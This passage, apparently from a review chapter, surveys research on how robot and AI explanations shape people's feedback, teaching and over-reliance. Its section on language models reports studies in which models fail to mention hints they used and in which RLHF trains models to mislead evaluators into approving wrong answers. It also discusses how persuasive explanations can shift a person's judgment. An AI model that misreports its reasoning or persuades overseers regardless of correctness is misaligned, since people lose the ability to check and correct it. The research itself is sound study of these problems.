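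The scouts may have stopped improving because players kept accepting their proposals, which confirmed what the scouts already believed, or because fewer different routes remained as they approached the far corner. The levelling off could also reflect some scouts improving while others got worse. If players never used their understanding to choose answers, it would not have mattered when they acquired it. The timing explanation is therefore possible, but less well supported than the idea that players judged routes and rarely changed their answers because of detail.

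### Telling the explanations apart

In one condition of a new experiment, players could get either brief or full explanations and rate each route on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting it. The scouts would use a learning rule that took the strength of each rating into account. If the problem was that yes-or-no answers were too coarse, full explanations should then help the scouts learn more than brief ones do.

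In another condition, the scouts would start with mistaken weights and not learn from players' answers until round nine, so players would have eight rounds to read the explanations and practise judging routes. If timing was the problem, full explanations should have an advantage here even with two buttons. A version with one scout would test the attention explanation from the previous section. If detail helped in none of these conditions, the experimenters could tell some players to use their answers to correct the scouts, to see whether players can teach when they try.

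Such a study would need about 1,120 players, 280 in each of four groups, to detect that a change to the game raises the benefit of detail from 0 to 0.1 in tau. This assumes the standard deviation estimated earlier.

The existing data may allow an easier test. If the files in *Dataset from* record the features of each proposal as well as the answers, researchers could feed the answers from the second half of each game to a new scout that starts with equal weights. If the new scout learned more from the full-explanation group's answers than from the brief-explanation group's, this would suggest that players' better understanding did improve their feedback, but too late to help the original scouts. If it learned equally well from both, timing would be a less likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the scouts in the two groups had proposed different routes by then, and answers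 about some routes would have been more informative than answers about others.

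## Explanations that tell the person what to correct

Players in the scout game had to work out for themselves which of the scouts' priorities were wrong, and had only two buttons for correcting them. A *targeted explanation* names what the robot is unsure of, so the person can address it. If the person can also reply with more than yes or no, for example by demonstrating the task again, the explanation is more likely to change what the robot learns.

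### How a robot can find a neglected goal

Merker and colleagues designed such explanations for the robot that carries a coffee cup past a laptop. A person teaches it by guiding its arm. She wants it to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and other people, but finds it hard to concentrate on all four goals at once.

In their model, the chance that she gives a particular demonstration depends on how much each goal matters to her and on how much attention she pays to it:

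chance of a demonstration ∝ e^(a₁w₁f₁ + a₂w₂f₂ + a₃w₃f₃ + a₄w₄f₄)

Each w is a goal's weight, each f is how well the demonstration does on that goal, and each a is how much attention she pays to it. The demonstrations depend only on the products of attention and weight. If she pays no attention to the laptop, they will look the same however much she cares about it. Standard methods assume equal attention to every goal, so they treat a neglected goal as an unimportant one.

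To find neglected goals, the robot measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. Someone who is careful about the laptop will pass it at a similar distance each time, while the distance will vary more for someone who isn't thinking about it. Some goals naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who pursued or ignored each goal and recorded how much it varied in both cases.

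Suppose the distance to the laptop has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres among simulated demonstrators who attend to it and 10 among those who ignore it. If distances follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 10 across five real demonstrations is about 25 times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop. A standard deviation of 5 would be about 3.6 times as likely from someone who attended to it. The robot compares all 16 combinations of neglected goals in this way and picks the most probable.

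A goal, such as the distance to a fork, can also vary because nobody cares about it. Merker and colleagues therefore had a language model judge beforehand which goals a typical person would consider necessary. The robot then tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the neglected goal and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

This request changes what the person attends to, so the robot should interpret the new demonstrations differently from the old ones. Suppose the cup and the laptop both have a true weight of 0.5. In ten old demonstrations, the person gave the cup her full attention (1) and the laptop very little (0.1). In three new ones, she gave the laptop 1 and the cup 0.1. The table uses a simple average over the demonstrations as the robot's estimate.

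| | Cup upright | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Apparent weight in the old demonstrations | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Apparent weight in the new demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Estimate if the robot pools all 13 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Estimate if the robot allows for attention | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pooling the old and new demonstrations improves the robot's estimate for the laptop but worsens its estimate for the cup, because she is less careful with the cup in the new demonstrations and the robot concludes that spills matter less. Merker and colleagues avoid this by assuming that she paid high attention to the named goal in the new demonstrations and low attention to it in the old ones. They assume the reverse for the other goals.

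In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. It generally learned the true weights faster by asking about the goals its test had picked out than by asking about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a robot that knew which goals the demonstrator had neglected. But the simulated demonstrators followed the same model of attention that the robot used to interpret their demonstrations, and real people might not.

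### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it began by performing the task according to its current estimate, so that people could see what it got wrong. In the third, it named the goal it had neglected. Everyone tried all three conditions, with the order balanced across participants. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned to avoid people and three for one that had not learned to avoid the laptop.

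The researchers trained the robot on each person's demonstrations together with a fixed set of old ones. They then took the movements that the robot rated best and scored them by the true weights, relative to the range of scores available.

| | No guidance | Watching the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | 0.021 |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
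| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The robot improved only in the explanation condition, and the improvement was small, about 2 per cent of the available range. In the other two conditions, the new demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. The difference between conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

Workload and preference did not differ significantly, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference in either. Some participants liked watching the robot because it gave them a specific movement to correct. But after watching, people often misjudged which goal the robot had failed to learn.

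### How much of the gain came from the person

The robot used the separate weighting only after an explanation, because the weighting depends on what the robot had asked the person to attend to. The comparison therefore reflects changes in both what people demonstrated and how the robot interpreted their demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the weighting. When the robot pooled the old and new demonstrations, those given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With separate weighting, the same demonstrations changed it by 0.021. When the researchers applied this weighting in all three conditions, the averages still favoured the explanation, but the differences were not significant (p ≥ 0.183).

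Much of the gain therefore came from the robot having information about what it had asked the person to focus on. This is still a benefit of the explanation, because a robot that gave no guidance would have to infer what the person had in mind. But the gain is weaker evidence that the explanation made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

The scouts had no such advantage, because they learned from answers in the same way in every group. A scout that took account of what the player had read might have learned more, and full explanations might then have helped it more than brief ones.

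The explanations changed how people taught. Most participants reported emphasising the goal the robot named, and they became less consistent about the other goals. For example, when the robot asked about people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance.

However, participants hardly improved on the named goal. Their average score for keeping away from people was 0.418 after an explanation and 0.412 without guidance, and for the laptop it was 0.380 and 0.378. Merker and colleagues found that participants understood the request in two ways. Some kept the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the cup closer. So even an explanation that names the right goal can leave people unsure what to demonstrate.

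In this study, the explanation always named the right goal. If a robot's test identified the wrong goal, the person would focus on one she had already taught well. The robot would then discount her good earlier demonstrations of that goal, along with anything the new ones showed about the goal she had neglected.

The test is also likely to miss some gaps. If the laptop always sits in a corner, every demonstration will pass it at a similar distance, and the robot may conclude that the person is being careful. More generally, a robot can ask about a goal only if it detects its own uncertainty. The hurried scout could be confident that time matters most. A commander who waited for it to ask a question would then miss the mistake, which a commander who saw all of its weights would notice.

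Finally, the robot both stated its uncertainty and told people what to focus on, so an instruction to focus on the laptop might have worked just as well without any explanation. Researchers could test this by adding a condition with only the instruction, in which the robot uses the same separate weighting.

### Editing the explanation itself

If a system shows people everything it relies on, they can look for its mistakes themselves. In *explanatory debugging*, people correct the system through the same display that explains it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning, where people repeatedly correct a system as it learns. The overview treats the understanding that explanations give people as separate from the control they gain over the system.

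Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the idea with EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders. It shows users the words it relies on, and a pair of bars for each word shows how strongly that word points to either folder. Users can add words, remove them or drag the bars.

The program estimates how common a word is in each folder by adding 1 to its count, so that no estimate is zero, and dividing by the folder's word count plus the number of different words across the folders. Suppose each folder contains 200 words of text, there are 100 different words altogether, and "stanley" (from hockey's Stanley Cup) appears three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. The estimates are (3 + 1)/(200 + 100) for hockey and (0 + 1)/(200 + 100) for baseball, so the word favours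 hockey by four to one.

Dragging the hockey bar upwards increases the number the program adds. If that number rises from 1 to 9, the hockey estimate becomes 12/308, and the word "stanley" favours hockey by nearly 12 to 1. To get the same result by sorting messages, the user would have to find hockey messages that contained "stanley" at least eight more times.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve the program, which started with only five example messages in each folder. Of these people, 37 could only label messages with the folder they belonged in, while the other 40 could also see and edit the program's explanations. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's choices that are right with the share of relevant messages it finds.

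| | Labels only | Explanations and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16 per cent | 0.34 per cent |
| F1 at the end if the program used every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who got explanations and could make edits produced a better program than the labels-only group and achieved about twice as much with each action. The researchers found no difference in workload. The program that participants used chose ten words by itself, and only the editing group could add more. The last row gives the results after the researchers retrained it offline on every word in the labelled messages. In that test, the labels-only group did better because they had provided nearly four times as many labels.

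Editing is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. This makes it promising for teaching robots, because a person can label a message in seconds but may need much longer to demonstrate a household task.

The editing group also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program worked. Some of this difference may come from the test itself, because Kulesza and colleagues gave that group a list of important words like the one in the program to use during the test. The experiment also introduced explanations and editing together, so it cannot separate their effects. Someone might improve the program just by adding obvious hockey words, without learning anything about how it works.

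Later research suggests that people find some edits easier than others. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people or simulated users corrected language-processing systems after seeing explanations. In one of these studies (Ribeiro et al., 2016), crowdworkers picked out words that a text classifier should not have been using. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier, and over three rounds it got better at classifying new text.

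But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also cite evidence that people concentrate on the few features that surprise them most, and that they are poor at adjusting weights. A commander might easily notice that a scout is ignoring devices but struggle to say whether the weight for devices should be 0.3 or 0.4. Corrections that improve individual predictions can also make the system worse overall. On the other hand, the review reports that people found it most frustrating to see explanations without being able to respond to them.

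### Understanding a recommender and improving it

An earlier experiment, reported in *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), gave everyone the same controls and varied only the explanation. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio service. They could rate songs, tell the service that a song was too mellow, or ask it to prefer garage rock and avoid music from the 1980s. All of them learned how to use these controls, and about half also had a 15-minute lesson on how the service chose songs.

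People who took the lesson understood the service better, and still did five days later (p < 0.001). But they were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists (p = 0.129). People's understanding at the end also did not predict how satisfied they were or whether they thought adjusting the service had been worth the effort. This resembles the contrast between full and brief explanations in the scout game, even though the radio listeners had far more ways to respond.

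People whose understanding improved during the five days were more likely to think the effort worthwhile (p = 0.041), although the improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers. They also tended to be more satisfied, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

People may instead have come to understand the service better because their adjustments were working. Kulesza and colleagues doubt that adjusting the service improved people's understanding, because the two were correlated only among those who took the lesson (0.39, compared with 0.01 for the others). But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between these correlations is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13).

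Kulesza and colleagues measured listeners' satisfaction because only the listeners could judge whether the music suited them. They note that the service had a limited library, so some listeners may have been unhappy with its selections however well they had taught it. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the service learned.

In this study, people whose mental models improved were somewhat more positive about the results, but the quality of their models at the end had no detectable effect. The 2015 paper cites the study, less accurately, as evidence that people with better mental models had more control over the system.

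### Helping people find the cause of a failure

People can often see that a robot has failed without knowing why. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a home robot that crashes into a coffee table when its owner asks for her glass mug. The robot fails because it has only handled ceramic and metal mugs, but she might reasonably think the table caused the crash.

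The person demonstrates the task once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as she did. If changing the glass mug to a ceramic one is enough, the program shows her the robot succeeding with the ceramic mug and asks whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies her demonstration with mugs of every material on its list and trains the robot on all of the copies.

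The mug owner's answer is as simple as accepting a scout's route, but the robot can learn much more from it because the question is about one property. A player who rejects a route doesn't say which of its gains or losses she objects to. In one of the test environments, objects can have 81 colours, so if someone answers that colour doesn't matter, the program can turn one demonstration into a training example for each colour.

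Peng and colleagues report that people identified irrelevant properties more accurately with this help, and that the robot needed fewer demonstrations. The approach requires a list of properties that might have caused the failure and a way to alter them in an image. If the cause was not on the list, such as a slippery handle, the program might find no explanation or produce a misleading one.

A robot's questions can also guide people, subject to the trade-off between informative and revealing questions described in the previous section. *Here's What I've Learned* tested this trade-off in simulations and with people. People learned no more about robots that asked only informative questions than about robots that asked random ones, while robots that asked only revealing questions learned no more about people's preferences than robots that asked random ones. Robots that balanced the two types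 of question avoided both problems.

The robots that asked only revealing questions are the most relevant to the scout experiment. If people had used what they discovered about a robot to give it much better answers, it should have learned more from revealing questions than from random ones. Perhaps people didn't do this, or perhaps the questions gave them too little opportunity.

### Better teaching without better understanding

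A message can also improve how someone teaches a robot without giving them an accurate picture of the robot. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a sudoku-like puzzle. In each of up to 25 turns, people showed the robot three tokens, which could differ in colour, shape or size. If all three were blue, for example, the robot learned the concept "blue".

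People also typed what they were trying to teach. The robot did not receive this text, but a language model compared it with what the robot had learned. One group received a score for how well the two matched, another learned only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received neither. Suppose someone tries to teach shapes and accidentally teaches colours. She can see from the score that something went wrong, whereas with the simpler feedback she would think she had succeeded.

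| | Mismatch score | Whether anything was learned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching score (out of 13) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| "I have a correct mental model" (out of 5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |

The group with mismatch scores taught clearly better than the group with neither kind of feedback (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the group with simpler feedback was much less certain. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and the result barely reached significance. A two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.10.

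Richter and colleagues conclude that the score also helped participants understand how the robot learns, because participants taught it more concepts as the session went on. Here they assume that better teaching must come from better understanding, which is the point in question. They acknowledge that participants did not report understanding the robot any better. Self-reports can be unreliable, so asking participants what the robot would learn from a new set of tokens would have been a better test.

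The paper is also unclear about how it calculates the score. In one example, a person intends to teach both colours and shapes, but the robot learns only colours. The paper gives this a mismatch of 0.5, but its formula would give 0 because it counts only the concepts the robot learned. If the program followed the formula, it would have told people they had succeeded completely when they had taught only half of what they intended.

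### Testing the message separately

The more promising designs point out a particular problem and give the person a way to correct it, such as demonstrating a neglected goal, removing a misleading word or ruling out an irrelevant property. This may be why they might succeed where the scouts' full explanations did not. But EluciDebug added explanations and editing at the same time, and Merker and colleagues' robot also changed how it interpreted demonstrations, so the effect of the explanations alone is unclear. When everyone used the same radio controls, better understanding brought no clear benefit.

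A new version of the scout game could vary the explanation and the controls separately. Half of the players would receive the current brief explanation, and the other half would also learn which goal the scouts were least sure about. Within each half, some players could only accept or reject routes, and others could also mark a goal as too high or too low. If naming the goal helped only the players who could mark it, that would suggest that accepting or rejecting routes didn't let players use what they knew. If marking goals helped just as much without the extra information, the benefit would come from the controls.

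Players would have to learn the mission from a description or use their own priorities, because if they saw the true weights on their screens, as in the original game, they could correct the scouts by comparing two lists. The researchers could also use the same answers to train two sets of scouts, one that takes account of what each player had read and one that ignores it. This would show how much of any gain came from the players' feedback and how much from the scouts' interpretation of it.

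## Explanations that change the person's judgment

An explanation can also make feedback worse. When a scout reports how much time a route saves, that may persuade the commander to accept the route even if it is wrong for her mission. Researchers call accepting a system's output when it is wrong *over-reliance*.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Suppose the scouts propose 100 routes, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad by the commander's true weights. An informative explanation helps her tell the good routes from the bad, while a persuasive one makes every route sound better.

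| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good routes accepted | 42 | 54 | 46 |
| Good routes rejected | 18 | 6 | 14 |
| Bad routes accepted | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Bad routes rejected | 24 | 28 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 58 per cent | 66 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Correct answers | 66 | 82 | 66 |

Both explanations raise the acceptance rate equally, so an experimenter who counted only acceptances could not tell which one had helped. The informative explanation produces 16 more correct answers. The persuasive one leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, because it makes her accept four more good routes and four more bad ones.

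Persuasion also makes each acceptance less useful to the robot. Without an explanation, the commander is 1.75 times as likely to accept a good route as a bad one. The ratio rises to 3 with the informative explanation and falls to 1.53 with the persuasive one. A robot that persuades her without accounting for this drop will overestimate how strongly her acceptance indicates a good route.

One answer swayed by an explanation can make the hurried scout's estimate of the commander's weights much less accurate. The scout proposes a route that gains one unit of time but loses one unit of devices. The commander should reject it because devices matter twice as much to her as time. A rejection would reduce the distance between the scout's estimate and her true weights from 0.24 to 0.13 after the first step of the scouts' learning rule, with the same settings as before. If "this route saves time" persuades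 her to accept, the distance grows to 0.36. A brief explanation is especially risky here because it recommends the route for the quality the scout overvalues.

In the scout experiment, the scouts learned more when players read explanations, so persuasion cannot have outweighed the benefits of explaining. It could still have made the gain smaller.

A scout's claim that a route will save time is a predicted outcome. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results on showing people such predictions, and they resemble those in the persuasive column. People seemed to override fewer of an AI system's wrong recommendations when they also saw the outcomes it predicted, but their decisions were almost equally accurate in all three conditions, at 65.5 to 66.9 per cent.

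### Labelling data for a system that learns

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied people whose answers trained a system, as the players' answers did in the scout game. Participants judged whether a person in a census database earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. The system selected the cases where its predictions were least certain and retrained itself after every answer.

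One group saw only the person's details. A second also saw the system's prediction and said whether it was right. A third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five details that had influenced it most. Each group had 12 people, and everyone labelled 20 cases for a system that had just started learning and 20 for one that had learned from about 200 correct labels.

| | No prediction | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
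|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the early system | 55.0 per cent | 58.3 per cent | 62.9 per cent |
| Correct labels for the early system | 66.7 per cent | 62.1 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| Early system's gain in accuracy (points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Agreement with the late system | 47.9 per cent | 55.8 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Correct labels for the late system | 54.2 per cent | 58.8 per cent | 55.0 per cent |

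People agreed with the predictions most often when they saw explanations, but they did not give more correct labels. Compared with predictions alone, explanations made people who had done well in 20 practice cases more accurate and people who had done badly less accurate (p = 0.03 for the difference between these effects). The weaker participants also became more likely to agree with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people's judgments stay too close to the first answer they see. The researchers had expected people who knew less about the task to benefit more.

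These results compare very small subgroups, so they are suggestive at best. Ghai and colleagues also detected no difference in what the system learned, but this is only weak evidence that anchoring is harmless. With 12 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The late system was unlikely to show a difference anyway, because its accuracy had already levelled off.

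Average workload was also higher with explanations than with no prediction (3.0 vs. 2.1 out of 5 for the early system, and 3.1 vs. 2.3 for the late one). The increase was significant only among people who already knew something about AI (p = 0.04). Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully.

The explanations also had benefits. People who saw them appropriately trusted the early system less and the late one more. They also rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones (p < 0.01), so they had some sense of when the system was wrong.

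The explanation group wrote 258 comments, 81 of which asked for a change in how much a detail counted, such as giving marital status less weight. People who saw only predictions mostly commented on the person's job. The explanations therefore led people to suggest more varied corrections, but the system learned only from the labels and did not use the comments.

### Explaining right and wrong advice

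An explanation that only persuades can improve people's decisions if the system is usually right. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five percentage points, people's accuracy rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points when the system is right 84 per cent of the time, but doesn't change when it is right half of the time.

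Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had mostly tested explanations from AI systems that were more accurate than people. The explanations seemed to help, but people would have done even better by always following the system. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate.

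The study had 1,626 participants across three tasks, with about 100 in each condition. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some people worked alone, and others saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

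In the beer task, people were right 82 per cent of the time when working alone, 89 per cent when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when the system also explained its recommendation. The last two figures did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), and adding explanations brought no significant improvement in the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions were a particularly demanding test. One of the researchers had written an argument for every possible answer, so people read a competent argument even when the system recommended a wrong answer.

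The exception was book reviews, where explaining the recommendation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every question whether they were right. A commander who never sees the route she turned down would not get that feedback.

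Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative to the system's recommendation. If a review began with praise and ended with complaints, for example, the display could highlight both. In a pilot study, this seemed to reduce over-reliance, but it also helped less when the system was right. They then designed a display that showed the alternative only when the system was unsure. People agreed less with the system's uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

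Even so, people liked the human-written versions of this display. In the beer task, 70 per cent of those who saw them found the system's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65 and 49 per cent for book reviews, and 63 and 45 per cent for logic questions.

The scouts' full explanation resembles the two-sided display because it lists a route's drawbacks as well as its benefits. It might therefore have made players reject more bad routes but also a few more good ones, which would have reduced its advantage over a brief explanation.

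A new experiment could isolate persuasion by showing all players the full panel and randomly varying which of a route's true benefits the opening sentence names. Players who had read the panel would learn nothing new from that sentence. If they accepted the route more often when the sentence named speed than when it named devices, the sentence would have changed their judgment.

### Making mistakes easy to check

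In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people over-rely on a system when checking it takes too much effort for what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

In the experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

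In the first study, which had 340 participants, the line reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not detectably in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The line saves little work in small mazes, which are easy to solve without help, but following it through a large maze is much faster than solving the maze.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group received the same path as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right", instead of a line, so they had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and no fewer than people who received no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

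In a study with 114 people, paying 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance. The system was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so someone who always followed it would lose an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower one. The scout players took part for course credit, so they may have had little reason to check each route carefully.

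These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance is avoidable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because people can see the flaw in a path to the wrong exit. Refuting an argument for a wrong answer to a logic question may take as long as answering the question, which could be why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit.

A commander can check whether a scout's trade-offs suit her mission, even when she cannot check its reports about ground she has never seen. The scout could make this easier by stating the condition its choice depends on, such as "This route is better only if a unit of time matters more than a unit of devices." She would see at once that the condition is false for her. Such a statement is shorter than the full panel and probably less persuasive than naming the benefit alone. Nobody appears to have tested it with the scouts.

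*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related remedy, which is to add a second explanation that corrects the most likely mistake people would make from the first. Xuan and colleagues argue that people tend to infer things an explanation never stated. For example, if a medical system names cholesterol as the largest factor in a woman's heart attack risk, she may conclude that lowering her cholesterol is enough. A second explanation could show that she would reduce the risk by lowering her blood pressure and exercising more. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal on users.

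### Explanations that fit the wrong answer

Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, separated the correctness of an AI system's advice from the correctness of its explanation. They asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs. Each person gave an answer, saw the system's answer with an explanation, and could then change their own. The explanation was either a written description or the three most similar images from the system's training data.

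Each participant saw 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the system had named, even when that was the wrong species. When the advice was wrong, a "correct" set of images therefore showed three birds of the wrong species, while an incorrect set included other species.

The images had a large effect on the 42 bird experts who saw them. When experts were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if the images did not fit the system's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if they saw three images that did (p < 0.001). Written descriptions did not have this effect.

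When the advice was right, images consistent with it made people more likely to switch to the correct answer. Consistent explanations therefore persuaded people whether or not the advice was right, much like the persuasive explanation in the table of routes.

Since everyone received some explanation, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without one. The system was also wrong half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how explanations affected non-experts, so its findings about experts are safer to use.

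Images can also protect people from bad advice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people made more accurate decisions with examples than with explanations that listed important features. When one example did not fit, they compared the examples more carefully. The two studies are compatible, because people can see from conflicting examples that the system is uncertain, but they get no such warning when the examples agree. A robot that tidies up its explanations to make them more convincing may remove the signs that would have prompted people to correct it.

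### Explanations from language models

The scouts' explanations came from the same value estimate that drove their plans, so the panel showed the weights they used. A language model generates its explanation as more text, which may not match the process that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints to the answers and found that the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20 per cent. The models date from early 2025, so the exact rate may not apply to current ones.

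A person who corrects such an explanation may be correcting a process that the model did not use. A scout that worked this way could report devices as its top priority while still planning for speed. The commander would believe the report, expect the next route to stop for devices, and misinterpret the scout's behaviour when the route skipped them.

Language models can also produce long explanations easily. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that better reflected the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but how people respond to length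 is less likely to have changed.

Training that rewards a model for winning people's approval can make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a common form of such training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for questions about long texts and 18 per cent for programming problems.

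The scout system had a mild version of the same incentive because it adapted its wording to players' ratings. But templates limited what its explanations could include, and a language model has far more freedom to find wording that people approve of.

Language models can also help people find mistakes. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to computer code. The critic models sometimes invented problems, but people working with a critic model reported fewer invented problems than the model did alone.

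A critique gives reasons to reject an answer, which an ordinary explanation may leave out. For example, a critique of a scout's route might be that it saves time by leaving two devices unchecked. Like the explanation of the alternative in the review tasks, a critique could also lead the commander to reject a good route, so experimenters would need to count both bad routes accepted and good routes rejected.

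### Mistakes about facts and changes in priorities

When a commander judges a route, she has to decide what it would achieve and how much each result matters. Most of the experiments above concern the first judgment, because mazes, birds and logic questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's priorities. Their findings should carry over when an explanation misleads a person about what a plan will do, since a commander who wrongly believes that a route passes a device is making the same sort of mistake as someone who follows a maze path through a wall.

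The study by Ghai and colleagues is relevant in another way, because it shows how anchoring could affect any system that learns from people's acceptances and rejections. Its finding about people with little task knowledge is harder to apply, because a commander knows her mission well but knows little about the terrain. An explanation might help her apply her priorities while misleading her about the route.

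None of these studies shows whether an explanation changes how much a goal matters to someone. The scout experiment could not show this either, because players worked with assigned weights. In ordinary use, a person who repeatedly hears how much time a robot has saved might come to care more about speed.

This would make the robot appear to learn. Suppose the commander's priorities moved halfway towards the hurried scout's estimate while the estimate stayed the same. Her weights would then be 0.35 for devices, 0.30 for time, 0.25 for exploration and 0.10 for resources. The distance between the two sets of weights would fall from 0.24 to 0.12, and tau would rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

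Such a change is not necessarily bad, since she may have learned something about why speed matters. To tell this change apart from the robot's learning, researchers would have to measure people's priorities before and after the interaction and compare them with those of people who received no explanations.

They should also check whether any change lasts after the robot has gone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer's group in which people identified architectural styles with an AI system's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both with that help and later when they worked alone.
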